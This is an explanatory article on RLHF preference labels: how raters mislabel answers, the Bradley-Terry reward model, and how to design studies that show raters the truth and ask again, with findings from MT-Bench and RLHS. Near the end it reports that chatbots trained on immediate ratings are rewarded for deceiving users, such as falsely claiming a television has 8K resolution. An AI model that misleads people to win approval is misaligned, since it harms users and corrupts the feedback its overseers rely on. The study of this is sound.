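# Showing raters the truth after they judge, and counting how many change their preference

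## Why a preference label can be a mistake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as summarising a letter or explaining a diagnosis. The people who compare the answers are called raters (many papers say labelers or annotators), and each recorded choice is a preference label. Some labels express what the rater values, but others are mistakes that the rater would take back after learning something they had overlooked or never knew. The recorded data doesn't show which labels are mistakes. One way to find out is to record the choice, show the rater the truth (a verified answer, a hidden flaw, or how things turned out), and ask again.

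### From choices to a trained system

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the method. It describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. In the last step, InstructGPT wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT towards higher scores,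 with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The contractors supplied no labels for that step. If the reward model has learned to score a certain kind of bad answer highly, the training pushes InstructGPT towards writing it.

Raters compare pairs of answers instead of giving each a mark out of ten. The usual reason, given in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that people's marks are inconsistent and comparisons cope with this better. Many interfaces do let raters indicate how much better one answer is, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce this to which answer the rater preferred before they train the reward model. Lambert also notes that outsiders do not know how the latest models mix human labels with labels from other AI systems.

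The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, which the reward model estimates as a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training fits the scores to the labels. For each label, it adjusts the scores to reduce −log P(chosen over rejected), which is large when the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

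The formula allows for one kind of error. It treats choices as a noisy reflection of the answers' strengths, so a rater will sometimes pick the weaker answer, most often when the two are close. It has no separate term for an error that raters make regularly and in the same direction. Suppose seven raters in ten overlook a false statement and choose the answer that contains it. The best fit to those ten labels puts the false answer ahead by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, as if it were the better answer. Adding raters who make the same error at the same rate makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

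*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model comes from matching players in games, and that it had been unclear why it should apply to comparisons of answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that RLHF assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the signal where they disagree. The first assumption fails when a label expresses no preference, and the second fails when a rater makes a mistake.

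### One label, two stories

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. Answer A is friendly, well organised and easy to read, but its fourth sentence gives a daily maximum that is double the true one. The rater prefers it to Answer B, which gives the right figure in one flat sentence.

One possibility, the oversight story, is that the rater missed the wrong figure, perhaps because the prose was so smooth. This rater cares about people not poisoning themselves and would be appalled to learn of the error. Another, the trade-off story, is that the rater saw the error and still preferred A, thinking that readability matters more and that anyone taking the pills will read the packet. In both cases the label is recorded as "A over B" and adds the same term to the reward model's training loss.

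Developers would want to respond differently to a rater who missed an error and a rater who knowingly traded accuracy for fluency. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Those remedies suit the rater who missed the error. The other rater would learn nothing from a fact-check, and developers who overrule that rater are replacing the rater's values with their own. That may well be right for painkillers, but it is different from correcting a mistake.

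Both oversight and trade-off probably occur in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of answers from two datasets on which raters had disagreed, and assigned causes to each disagreement. Errors contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other, while the length of the answers contributed to 38 and 44 percent. The researchers note that errors can be hard to detect (oversight), or that raters may judge their impact differently (trade-off). Because they assigned causes from their own reading of the answers, the percentages cannot show how the errors divide between the two.

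### Why more choices do not settle it

An obvious next step is to collect more labels from the same rater, using two plain answers that differ only in the figure. If the rater picks the correct one, it is sensible to infer that they give accuracy some weight. But this inference assumes that the rater picks what they want when the text is plain, which the labels do not establish.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such premise is always necessary. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner p represents everything that turns those wants into actions, including reasoning, inattention and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, p(R) = π, which is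 a complete list of what the person does in every situation. An observer sees π and wants to infer R. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore R and always return π.

For the painkiller label, at least these accounts fit:

| What the rater wants | How the rater gets from wanting to choosing | Result |
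|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above all | Misses wrong figures in fluent prose | A |
| Fluency above all | Makes no errors | A |
| Nothing in particular | Picks A regardless | A |
| Accuracy, and dislikes fluency | Reliably picks the less wanted answer | A |

The observer in the argument already knows π perfectly. The extra label from the two plain answers is one more entry in π, and each account in the table can be extended to cover it.

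Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest account that fits does not rule out silly accounts like those in the last two rows. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. By that measure, the silly accounts are among the simplest. "Wants nothing, does π" takes hardly more code than π itself. Flipping the sign of both the wants and the planner, so that a person fails perfectly at pursuing the opposite of their goals, adds a few characters to any sensible account. The sensible account is long because it has to specify which biases occur, when, and how strongly. They offer this last claim as a conjecture with supporting arguments, and the comparison of lengths assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, but their first theorem depends on neither the conjecture nor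 that assumption.

People recognise each other's mistakes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs can't be learned from observation alone. An observer can therefore tell an oversight from a trade-off if they bring in an assumption from outside the labels.

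### What asking again adds

An appendix to the same paper describes a poker hand in which Alice has a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be fond of Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence to mean that he has the tens. The call fits both aims, although they are opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann add in a footnote that with a human Alice one could find out which aim she had by watching her in other circumstances, for instance when she knew Bob's hand. That is close to asking raters again after showing them the truth.

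In a reveal, the researcher records the rater's choice, tells the rater that the maximum in A is double the safe one and that the figure in B is right, and then asks the same question again. Both stories explain the original choice of A, but the rater should switch to B if the oversight story is true and stay with A if the trade-off story is true.

This assumes that the choice a rater makes knowing the facts is a better guide to the rater's values than the choice made without them. For that to hold, the reveal must have changed what the rater knows and little else. The second answer is still only behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as well, and someone could insist that the correction rattled the rater and that the first choice was the genuine one. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating a person's verdict on their own rationality as neutral, since such verdicts shift with culture,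 the order of the questions and the way the issue is presented. Still, the assumption is modest, and most raters would probably accept it about themselves, since few people who had unknowingly recommended an overdose would defend that choice once they knew.

Under that assumption, a **rater mistake** is a label that the rater would withdraw if they knew and understood the relevant facts. A **reversal** occurs in a study when the rater switches to the other option after the reveal. A **kept choice** is one that the rater still endorses after the reveal. The **reversal rate** is the number of reversals divided by the number of choices followed by a reveal.

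A rater who feels pushed may reverse a choice that was not a mistake, and a rater who misunderstands the correction may keep a choice that was. Estimating the share of mistaken labels therefore takes a calculation beyond counting reversals. The definition also compares a label with the rater's own values, so a label that is not a mistake can still favor a false answer. In the trade-off story, for example, answer A is dangerous but the rater makes no rater mistake. Lambert similarly notes that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. If both painkiller answers had overstated the dose, a rater who learned of the flaw in A and still chose A might be consistent.

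Economists and psychologists use "preference reversal" for an effect that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Ghafouri and colleagues cite it as evidence that people construct preferences on the spot. In that effect, people reverse when asked in a different way about the same facts, whereas raters who reverse after a reveal are answering the same question with new information.

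### How raters come to mislabel

The simplest cause is that the rater did not read all of the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) had 300 online participants judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with three participants per pair. The screen blurred all the text except where the mouse pointed, so the mouse track roughly recorded what each participant read. Participants often decided before they had finished reading. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, and the skipped words clustered towards the end. A rater would therefore have a fair chance of missing a wrong dosage in the last sentence.

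It is harder to say how much harm the skipping does. Participants who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed, and de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily spoil the labels. But agreement is a weak test, since three people who all stop before the last sentence can all miss the same error there and still agree. Skipping can also be reasonable when one answer is plainly worse from its first line. The study did not show participants the truth after they judged, so we don't know how many of their choices they would have taken back. Participants also read through a moving window, which is less natural than ordinary reading.

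Other raters read every word but lack the expertise to see what is wrong. Someone with no medical training can read the doubled maximum dose and not notice the error. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. Those skills are useful, but a rater can have them without knowing the safe dose of a drug.

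Even expert raters can misjudge answers when they aren't shown a relevant fact. A pharmacist comparing two answers, for example, may not know that the person asking has liver disease. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their contractors could misjudge what a user wanted, because the contractors had not written most of the prompts.

Lastly, a rater can hold false beliefs about the system itself. A rater who thinks it looks up every figure in a medical database will accept the dosage without checking it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs about a system affect preferences by asking people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious, both driving legally. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it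 drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crashes favoured the cautious clips more (p = 0.015), although both groups judged clips from the same pool. The effect was small, each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Neither group differed significantly from a control group that saw no introductory video, so the experiment is better evidence that beliefs about a system can change labels than that raters ordinarily start with false beliefs.

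## How a study that reveals the truth and asks again is built

The painkiller rater can switch for the right reason only if the figure in Answer A is wrong and the rater understands this. The second question must also be neutral. Most of the design work goes into meeting these conditions.

### From the pair to the second answer

Researchers start by choosing pairs of responses that contain a claim they can check, such as a maximum dose, a sum or a piece of code, rather than a quality like the warmth of a condolence letter. The claim also has to matter to the person asking, because a rater who keeps the same preference after learning that a name was misspelt tells us very little. Choosing pairs this way limits how widely the result applies, so a reversal rate for medical facts may not hold for poems.

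The rater then picks an answer, and the researchers record how much better it seemed and how sure the rater was. These can differ, because a rater may be certain that A is only slightly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat assistants should use what they remember about a user, had participants choose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. If researchers don't record strength in a reveal study, they can't tell whether the reversals come mainly from weak preferences.

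Logging which passages each rater had on screen also helps. Time on the page is a poor substitute because people reread. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, participants left a section of the text and later returned to it in about 54 percent of trials. A rater who spent two minutes on the painkiller pair may have read the opening twice and never read the dose.

The study next needs a ground truth, an answer or fact that someone establishes independently of the rater and the system under test. For example, two pharmacists could each check the dose against the official leaflet without knowing which answer raters preferred. If the pharmacists disagree, the researchers drop that pair of answers.

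Raters must not see this truth before they first choose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected votes on chat assistants' answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, voters could look at a reference solution before voting. This is sensible for collecting accurate labels, but voters who had looked would have learned nothing new from seeing the same solution afterwards.

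Everyone in the reveal group should then get the reveal, including raters who chose the correct answer. If only the others get a message, receiving it hints that they chose badly. The message should state only the fact, for instance that the daily maximum in Answer A is double the leaflet's. Raters should then be asked which answer goes above the leaflet's maximum, to check that they understood. If a rater gets this wrong and keeps A, that choice doesn't show how much they value accuracy. Dropping such raters can skew the sample towards careful readers, so it is best to report the results with and without them.

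Only then do the researchers ask for the choice again.

### Five kinds of reveal

Researchers can reveal several things, and a reversal means something different after each.

| Reveal | What the painkiller rater sees | What a reversal suggests | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answer | The leaflet's maximum, with no comment on A or B | The rater wanted the right figure and didn't know it | Deference to an official source |
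| Pointed-out flaw | A note that A's maximum is double the leaflet's | The rater had missed the error | The note gave one defect too much prominence |
| Argued objection | A case for preferring B | The argument convinced the rater | Skilful wording, or a wish to agree |
| Outcome | What happened to someone who followed A | The rater regrets the choice, given the result | Luck |
| Inconsistency | The rater's own statement that accuracy comes first, next to the choice of A | The choice broke a rule the rater accepts | A wish to look consistent |

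Raters who are shown a verified answer compare it with A and B themselves and reach their own conclusions, but some will compare badly and keep A out of confusion. Pointing out A's flaw removes that risk, but it lets the researchers choose which errors raters hear about. For example, a note about A alone is one-sided if B fails to warn people with liver disease. A fair note lists every serious error in either answer.

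When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter its verdict and offered three buttons for keeping the vote, changing it or rejecting the verdict. An objection like this mixes facts with opinions about what matters. Nobody had first established that GPT-4 was right, so a voter who switched could have been moving away from the truth.

Showing raters the outcome gives them information that nobody had when they chose. Someone may regret following sound advice after a rare allergic reaction, while someone else may follow bad advice to double a dose once and feel fine. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given straight after a shopping chatbot's advice with ratings given after the evaluator saw where the advice had led. The study also varied how much of the outcome the evaluator saw. This matters because a buyer may discover that a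 television lacks the promised resolution without ever learning that a cheaper one had it. A language model simulated the outcomes, so no real people suffered the consequences of bad advice. Researchers could also use simulation to show a typical result instead of a single lucky or unlucky one.

An inconsistency reveal needs no outside truth. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to obey. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them where they had broken a rule they'd picked. They could change the choice, give up the rule, do both or leave the conflict unresolved. This kind of reveal shows that a choice and a rule conflict, but not which one is wrong. The painkiller rater could resolve the conflict by deciding that accuracy doesn't come first after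 all.

Verified answers and pointed-out flaws are the best things to show raters when the goal is to find labels that a fact would overturn, because somebody has checked the information that prompts each reversal.

### How to word the second question

The obvious wording for the second question is "Do you still stand by your choice?" It is short and reminds raters of what they chose. But it also suggests there is reason for doubt, which encourages them to switch, and makes "yes" the easy reply, which encourages them to keep their choice. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel.

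An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people readily accept what they are told they chose. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of those choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify it. In 91 percent of the 200 swaps, participants did not object in their explanations. This figure probably overstates how many were fooled, because Wu counted only explicit objections and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. But whether or not they noticed, most people went along with the page. Raters who are reminded of their choice before being asked again may therefore endorse it when they would not if they saw the two answers afresh.

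Researchers can instead ask for a fresh blind choice. They show the same pair again with the truth revealed, hide the earlier choice, shuffle which answer is on the left and repeat the original question word for word, so the new label is directly comparable with the first. Raters asked again within minutes will often remember their first choice even though it is hidden. Waiting a few days would help, but some raters would not return. Some raters would also change their choice without the reveal, so the study needs a comparison group that chooses again without learning anything.

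Neither wording shows why a rater stays with A. To find out, researchers need to ask the rater separately whether the correction is right and which answer they would choose now.

| | Now chooses B | Still chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that A's dose is wrong | Probably a rater mistake | Probably a trade-off |
| Doesn't accept it | Pressure, or some unrelated reason | A dispute about the facts; the rater's values remain untested |

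The choice should come before the question about the facts. A rater who has just agreed that A contains a dangerous error may find it awkward to choose A, even if they prefer it. The comprehension test is less of a problem because it covers only the note's contents, and a rater can pass it while thinking the note is wrong.

In their laboratory experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck left earlier decisions in place unless the participant changed them. They worried that people online would click straight through, so in a second, online experiment they required participants to choose whether to keep or change each decision. The pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the two experiments. This is weak evidence that the default mattered little, although the online screen was simpler in other ways too. Requiring a choice adds little work and distinguishes raters who keep an answer from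 raters who ignore the question.

### Ties, payment and who is asked

If the first question allows a tie, the second should as well. A rater who moves from A to "about the same" has withdrawn the label without choosing B, so researchers should count this separately from a reversal. They also have to decide how freely to offer the tie. Zheng and colleagues told voters to use it sparingly and let each voter skip up to five questions when unsure. Forcing a choice produces labels from people with no real preference, who may later switch for no reason, but allowing skips removes the uncertain cases, which probably include many of the mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to opinion surveys dramatically changes the spread of answers, so reversal rates from studies with different options are hard to compare.

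Payment can change what the study measures. Suppose researchers pay a bonus for picking the factually correct answer. A rater who would knowingly trade accuracy for fluency will now pick the correct answer for the money, so the data won't show that trade-off. Nielsen and Rehbeck avoided this by paying people according to their own choices. At the end, dice selected one of the participant's decisions, original or revised, and the participant was paid according to it. Participants therefore had reason to take both kinds of decision seriously.

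Raters of chatbot answers have no lottery to win, so the simplest way to pay them is a flat fee, such as the $20 that Zheng and colleagues paid for judging 20 questions. Researchers could add a bonus for passing the comprehension test, which would reward attention without favouring either answer, but bonuses may achieve little. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking labels suggested by an AI system, paying the top performers extra made no meaningful difference to performance.

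A reversal also has to come from the person who made the label. If a contractor picks A and a pharmacist then picks B, they disagree, but neither has changed their mind. Raters may also choose differently for themselves than for others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, whereas Zheng and colleagues asked voters to act as impartial judges. Someone might accept a chatty, careless answer for themselves and reject it for a stranger. A study should keep the same instruction in both rounds so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a new role for a change in preference.

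Even with fixed instructions, raters may interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who reads it as "supportive" might keep A consistently, and researchers could mistake this for indifference to overdoses. Asking a few raters to explain the instruction in their own words would catch some of these cases.

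### Asking twice, or informing half the raters first

The design described so far asks each rater twice. Researchers could instead give a random half of the raters the correction before they judge, ask everyone once and compare the two halves. Economists often do this. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews studies that vary what respondents know, and gives advice on measuring how much the information changes people's beliefs as well as their choices.

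Raters who see the correction before judging have no earlier choice to defend or take back. Because raters were assigned at random, any systematic difference between the halves comes from the correction. But the comparison shows only the net shift. Suppose 60 of every 100 uninformed raters choose A, against 35 of every 100 informed ones. The correction might have moved 25 people from A to B and nobody the other way, or 35 from A to B and 10 from B to A. The comparison can't distinguish these cases or identify which labels were mistakes.

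Asking the same people twice shows who changed their preference and in which direction, but not why. People may keep their first answer to appear consistent, or change it because they guess that the researchers hope for a change.

Political scientists have tested how much this matters in surveys. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) used six studies to compare designs that question people repeatedly with designs that question them once. Their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that repetition made estimates substantially more precise and introduced "little to no bias". Many researchers have since relied on that result, but a later paper, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, objects that all six experiments used convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers,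 who may not respond to repetition as other people do. This objection may matter less here, because many paid raters are also practised at answering questions online.

A bigger difficulty is that those studies measured average effects. Asking people again can leave the average unbiased even if some switch their answers to please the researcher and just as many keep theirs out of pride. That would be harmless in a survey on tax policy, but the purpose of a reveal study is to find out which individual labels the raters would withdraw.

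Asking raters again also takes longer, and some leave before the end. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes that the expected gain in precision assumes the design doesn't shrink the sample. In a reveal study, the raters who leave may be those who resented being corrected, and losing them would raise the measured reversal rate.

The two designs work well together. Suppose that 45 percent of the raters asked twice choose A after the reveal, compared with 35 percent of those who had the correction from the start. The ten-point gap suggests that some of the raters asked twice are sticking with A because they had already chosen it.

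### Debriefing and deception

The word "debriefing" comes from the military, where officers question a pilot or agent who has returned from a mission. Psychologists borrowed it for the conversation after an experiment, when the researcher explains what the study was about and corrects anything false the participant was led to believe. This became a formal duty partly because of criticism of experiments such as Stanley Milgram's obedience studies in the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks.

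A reveal, like a debriefing, tells participants something true that they didn't know. But psychologists normally debrief people after collecting the data, and a reveal comes in the middle of the experiment, so a reveal study still needs a debriefing at the end.

Debriefing matters most for raters who never received a correction. Someone in a comparison group may read the doubled dose twice and go home believing it. The debriefing has to correct every harmful error the rater saw, whether or not it came up in a reveal. Researchers should also send it to raters who quit early.

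Consent is trickier, because warning raters that the study concerns hidden errors would make them more vigilant than they are in ordinary work, and the study would then underestimate how often they make mistakes. Researchers can reasonably and truthfully tell raters that AI systems wrote the answers, that some may contain errors, and that the full purpose will be explained at the end.

To find out how many people switch under pressure alone, researchers can use false reveals, in which they tell raters that a correct statement is wrong. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association permits such deception only if the value of the study justifies it and no workable alternative exists. It also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as is feasible and let participants withdraw their data.

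In Wu's experiment with raters, participants saw a written explanation of the swaps before they received the code that released their payment. They could withdraw their data and still be paid, but none withdrew it. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices altered people's later choices and even their voting intentions. The debriefing should therefore state which claims were false, rather than vaguely admit that "some information was inaccurate". With medical facts, it is better to avoid false reveals.

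### A specimen protocol for 300 pairs

In the following protocol, the researchers point out flaws to raters and make no false statements themselves. As in Wu, they draw 20 pairs for each rater from a pool of 300.

1. **Build the pool.** Collect real questions about medicines and pairs of answers from current chat assistants. Keep 240 pairs in which exactly one answer contains an error that could matter to the user, and 60 in which neither does. The 60 stop raters from assuming that every pair hides an error. Use errors that the assistants made by themselves, since planted ones may be easier or harder to spot.

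2. **Check it.** Two pharmacists work separately, without seeing which assistant wrote what. Replace any pair on which they disagree. For each pair they write a reveal note, which states the error and the correct information, or states that they found no error. They also write a placebo reveal, a message in the same form that gives no good reason to change the choice. It could truthfully mention that the same answer uses a brand name where the leaflet uses the generic one. Test the placebo notes on a few other people first, and rewrite any that they consider a real reason to switch.

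3. **Fix the analysis.** Before recruiting anyone, write down the main calculation, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding raters.

4. **Recruit 240 raters.** Take them from the workforce whose labels are in question, and pay a flat fee. Assign 180 at random to judge twice and 60 to judge once with the reveal note in view.

5. **Collect the first choices.** Each of the 180 judges 20 pairs on the five-point scale and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. No notes appear until all 20 choices are in, because a rater who has seen one correction will read the next pair more suspiciously.

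6. **Ask again.** After a break, the same 20 pairs return in a new order with the earlier choices hidden. Software assigns ten of them to the reveal, five to the placebo and five to no information. Tell raters that chance decides which pairs carry a note, so that they don't take a missing note as a clean bill of health.

| Condition | What the rater sees before the final choice | Judgments per pair | Total |
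|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | The pair again, with the reveal note | 6 | 1,800 |
| Placebo | The pair again, with the placebo note | 3 | 900 |
| No information | The pair again, with no note | 3 | 900 |
| Informed first | The pair for the first time, with the reveal note | 4 | 1,200 |

7. **Record the answer in parts.** After each note, the rater answers one question about its content. The rater then chooses on the original scale and, last, marks whether each answer contains a serious error. Raters in the no-information condition mark this too, which gives an idea of how many can spot the error unaided.

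8. **Count.** Take the first choices that favoured the flawed answer in the 240 pairs, and calculate for each condition what share switched to the sound one. The no-information condition gives the baseline change rate, which is how often raters change an answer when asked again with no new information. If raters first choose the flawed answer half the time, there will be about 720 such choices in the reveal condition and 360 in each of the other two. Chance alone would then blur the rates by at most about four and five percentage points respectively, and somewhat more in practice because the same raters and pairs recur. Report moves to a tie, disputed facts and failed comprehension tests separately.

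9. **Look for fatigue.** Compare the first five pairs of the second round with the last five. Nielsen and Rehbeck left placebos out of their own study because they feared tiring people, and they did find fewer revisions later in the session. Here the random order spreads any fatigue evenly over the conditions, but it could still lower all the rates.

10. **Debrief.** Before releasing payment, show each rater every error in their 20 pairs with the correct information beside it. Explain the placebo notes and the lottery, and offer to delete the rater's data at no loss of pay.

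## What raters and users did when shown an objection or an outcome

Researchers have already tried parts of this protocol, usually while studying something else. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed raters an argument against their vote and let them change it. In 2025, Liang and colleagues had people shop with a chatbot's help, told them whether the purchase met their needs, and asked for a second rating. Many people changed their vote or rating, but neither study measured how many would have done so without the new information.

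### GPT-4's objections to human votes

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace human judges of chat assistants. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a Meta model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. Fifty-eight human raters each judged answers to at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

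When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, a notice showed GPT-4's reasoning and three buttons for responding to it. Raters called the reasoning reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. By subtraction, they found the reasoning reasonable but were unwilling to change their vote in 41 percent, and did not find it reasonable in 25 percent.

| Button | Share of disagreements |
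|---|---|
| Reasonable, and I want to change my choice | 34% |
| Reasonable, but I keep my choice | 41% |
| Wrong judgment | 25% |

All three percentages are shares of the disagreements, so raters would have changed a much smaller share of their votes overall. In the 41 percent of disagreements where raters conceded the point but kept their vote, they may have cared more about something else or not wanted to back down.

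The paper's screenshot of the notice shows how useful an objection can be. A user had asked for four headlines about a bio-energy discovery that were catchy, accurate and careful about the ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 preferred Assistant A because none of Assistant B's headlines mentioned the ethics. A rater can check this in seconds, and one who had forgotten that part of the request has a good reason to switch. In this case, the notice worked much like a note pointing out a flaw.

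Other objections gave the rater nothing so definite to check. Zheng and colleagues print two verdicts by GPT-4 on the same pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer it saw first as the more detailed, citing dress code and language when that was A, and eye contact and styles of communication when it was B. Each verdict reads well by itself, and a rater who had voted the other way could honestly call either one reasonable. The researchers treated such contradictory verdicts as ties in their main results, but the example makes the 75 percent less impressive because it shows how easily GPT-4 could produce a plausible case for either side.

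### When the objection was wrong

GPT-4 also made plain errors as a judge. In one of the paper's examples, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 listed the right subtotals ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and judged B correct. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the two answers, it got $280. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answers had misled it.

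A second example asked how many whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Since x must lie strictly between −15 and 5, the answer is 19, counting from −14 to 4. Assistant A gave 19 with no working. Assistant B worked through the cases and arrived at 20. The researchers had told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself first, but it repeated B's steps, including the miscount, and chose B. This example would have been worse for a rater who had correctly voted for A, because the verdict presented orderly algebra for the wrong answer, while A had given only a number.

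Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it called an incorrect answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary instructions, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when it also had a solution it had written separately. Reference solutions would have protected some raters, but they don't report how often the objections that raters saw were right, or how many of the 34 percent moved towards the better answer.

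They write that GPT-4's judgments "may help humans make better judgments", but their measurements suggest only that GPT-4 was about as good as another competent rater. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85 percent of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The 34 percent is therefore closer to how often people gave way to a well-argued second opinion than to how often they had made a mistake.

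### The missing comparison

Some of these raters might have changed their vote without an objection. Zheng and colleagues report no control, such as a group asked "are you sure?" or a group that judged the pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who judged pairs twice favoured the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The other 32 percent is close to the 34 percent in MT-Bench, although nobody had told these participants anything new.

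The two figures can't simply be subtracted, because the studies gave people different chances to change their minds. The ten participants in the repeat study chose afresh after three days, whereas MT-Bench raters had voted moments earlier and had to press a button to take the vote back. People rarely forget or drift in a few seconds, so the baseline in MT-Bench was probably far below 32 percent. The repeat study is also so small that chance alone could move its figure by about 11 percentage points either way.

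Still, raters might be expected to waver more on the disputed votes than on votes in general. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on about 70 percent of the pairs from models of similar quality, and on nearly all the pairs where one model was much better. The notices therefore appeared more often on close calls, where many raters would have had only a weak preference.

The notices could also move votes only toward GPT-4's judgments, because raters who agreed with GPT-4 saw no objection, even when both were wrong. GPT-4 would therefore score higher as a judge if it were tested against labels collected this way.

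Researchers could repeat the study today using only questions with a checked answer and having a model argue, at random, for the correct or incorrect answer. If 40 percent of raters changed their judgment after arguments for the correct answer and 30 percent did so after arguments for the incorrect one, most of the changes would be due to persuasion. If the figures were 40 and 5 percent, an objection would be a fairly good way to find mistakes.

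### A shopping trip with the outcome revealed

Liang and colleagues told people what they had bought, without presenting any arguments. They reason that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on a prediction. A shopper who praises a chatbot's advice is guessing that the television will turn out well, and the chatbot has influenced that guess. Training a chatbot on such ratings rewards it for making people too optimistic.

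They put this formally by comparing two expected values. In both, U(s, z) is the benefit to a person in state of mind z when the true state of the world is s:

foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that the person now believes in

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that a separate model of the world predicts

A false claim that a television has 8K resolution raises the foresight value by changing what the person believes. It can't raise the hindsight value that way if the separate model is never given the claim, and it can lower the hindsight value by making the person buy the wrong set.

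A theorem in the appendix gives an upper limit on the error from showing the evaluator only part of the outcome. Suppose the evaluator watches N steps of the consequences, each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step varies within a range of size Δ. Ignoring everything after step N can then distort the comparison between two conversations by at most γ^(N+1)Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and less than 0.05 for N = 50. The theorem assumes that evaluators see those steps accurately and choose with the kind of random noise in the Bradley-Terry model, and it doesn't protect against a harm that appears after they stop watching.

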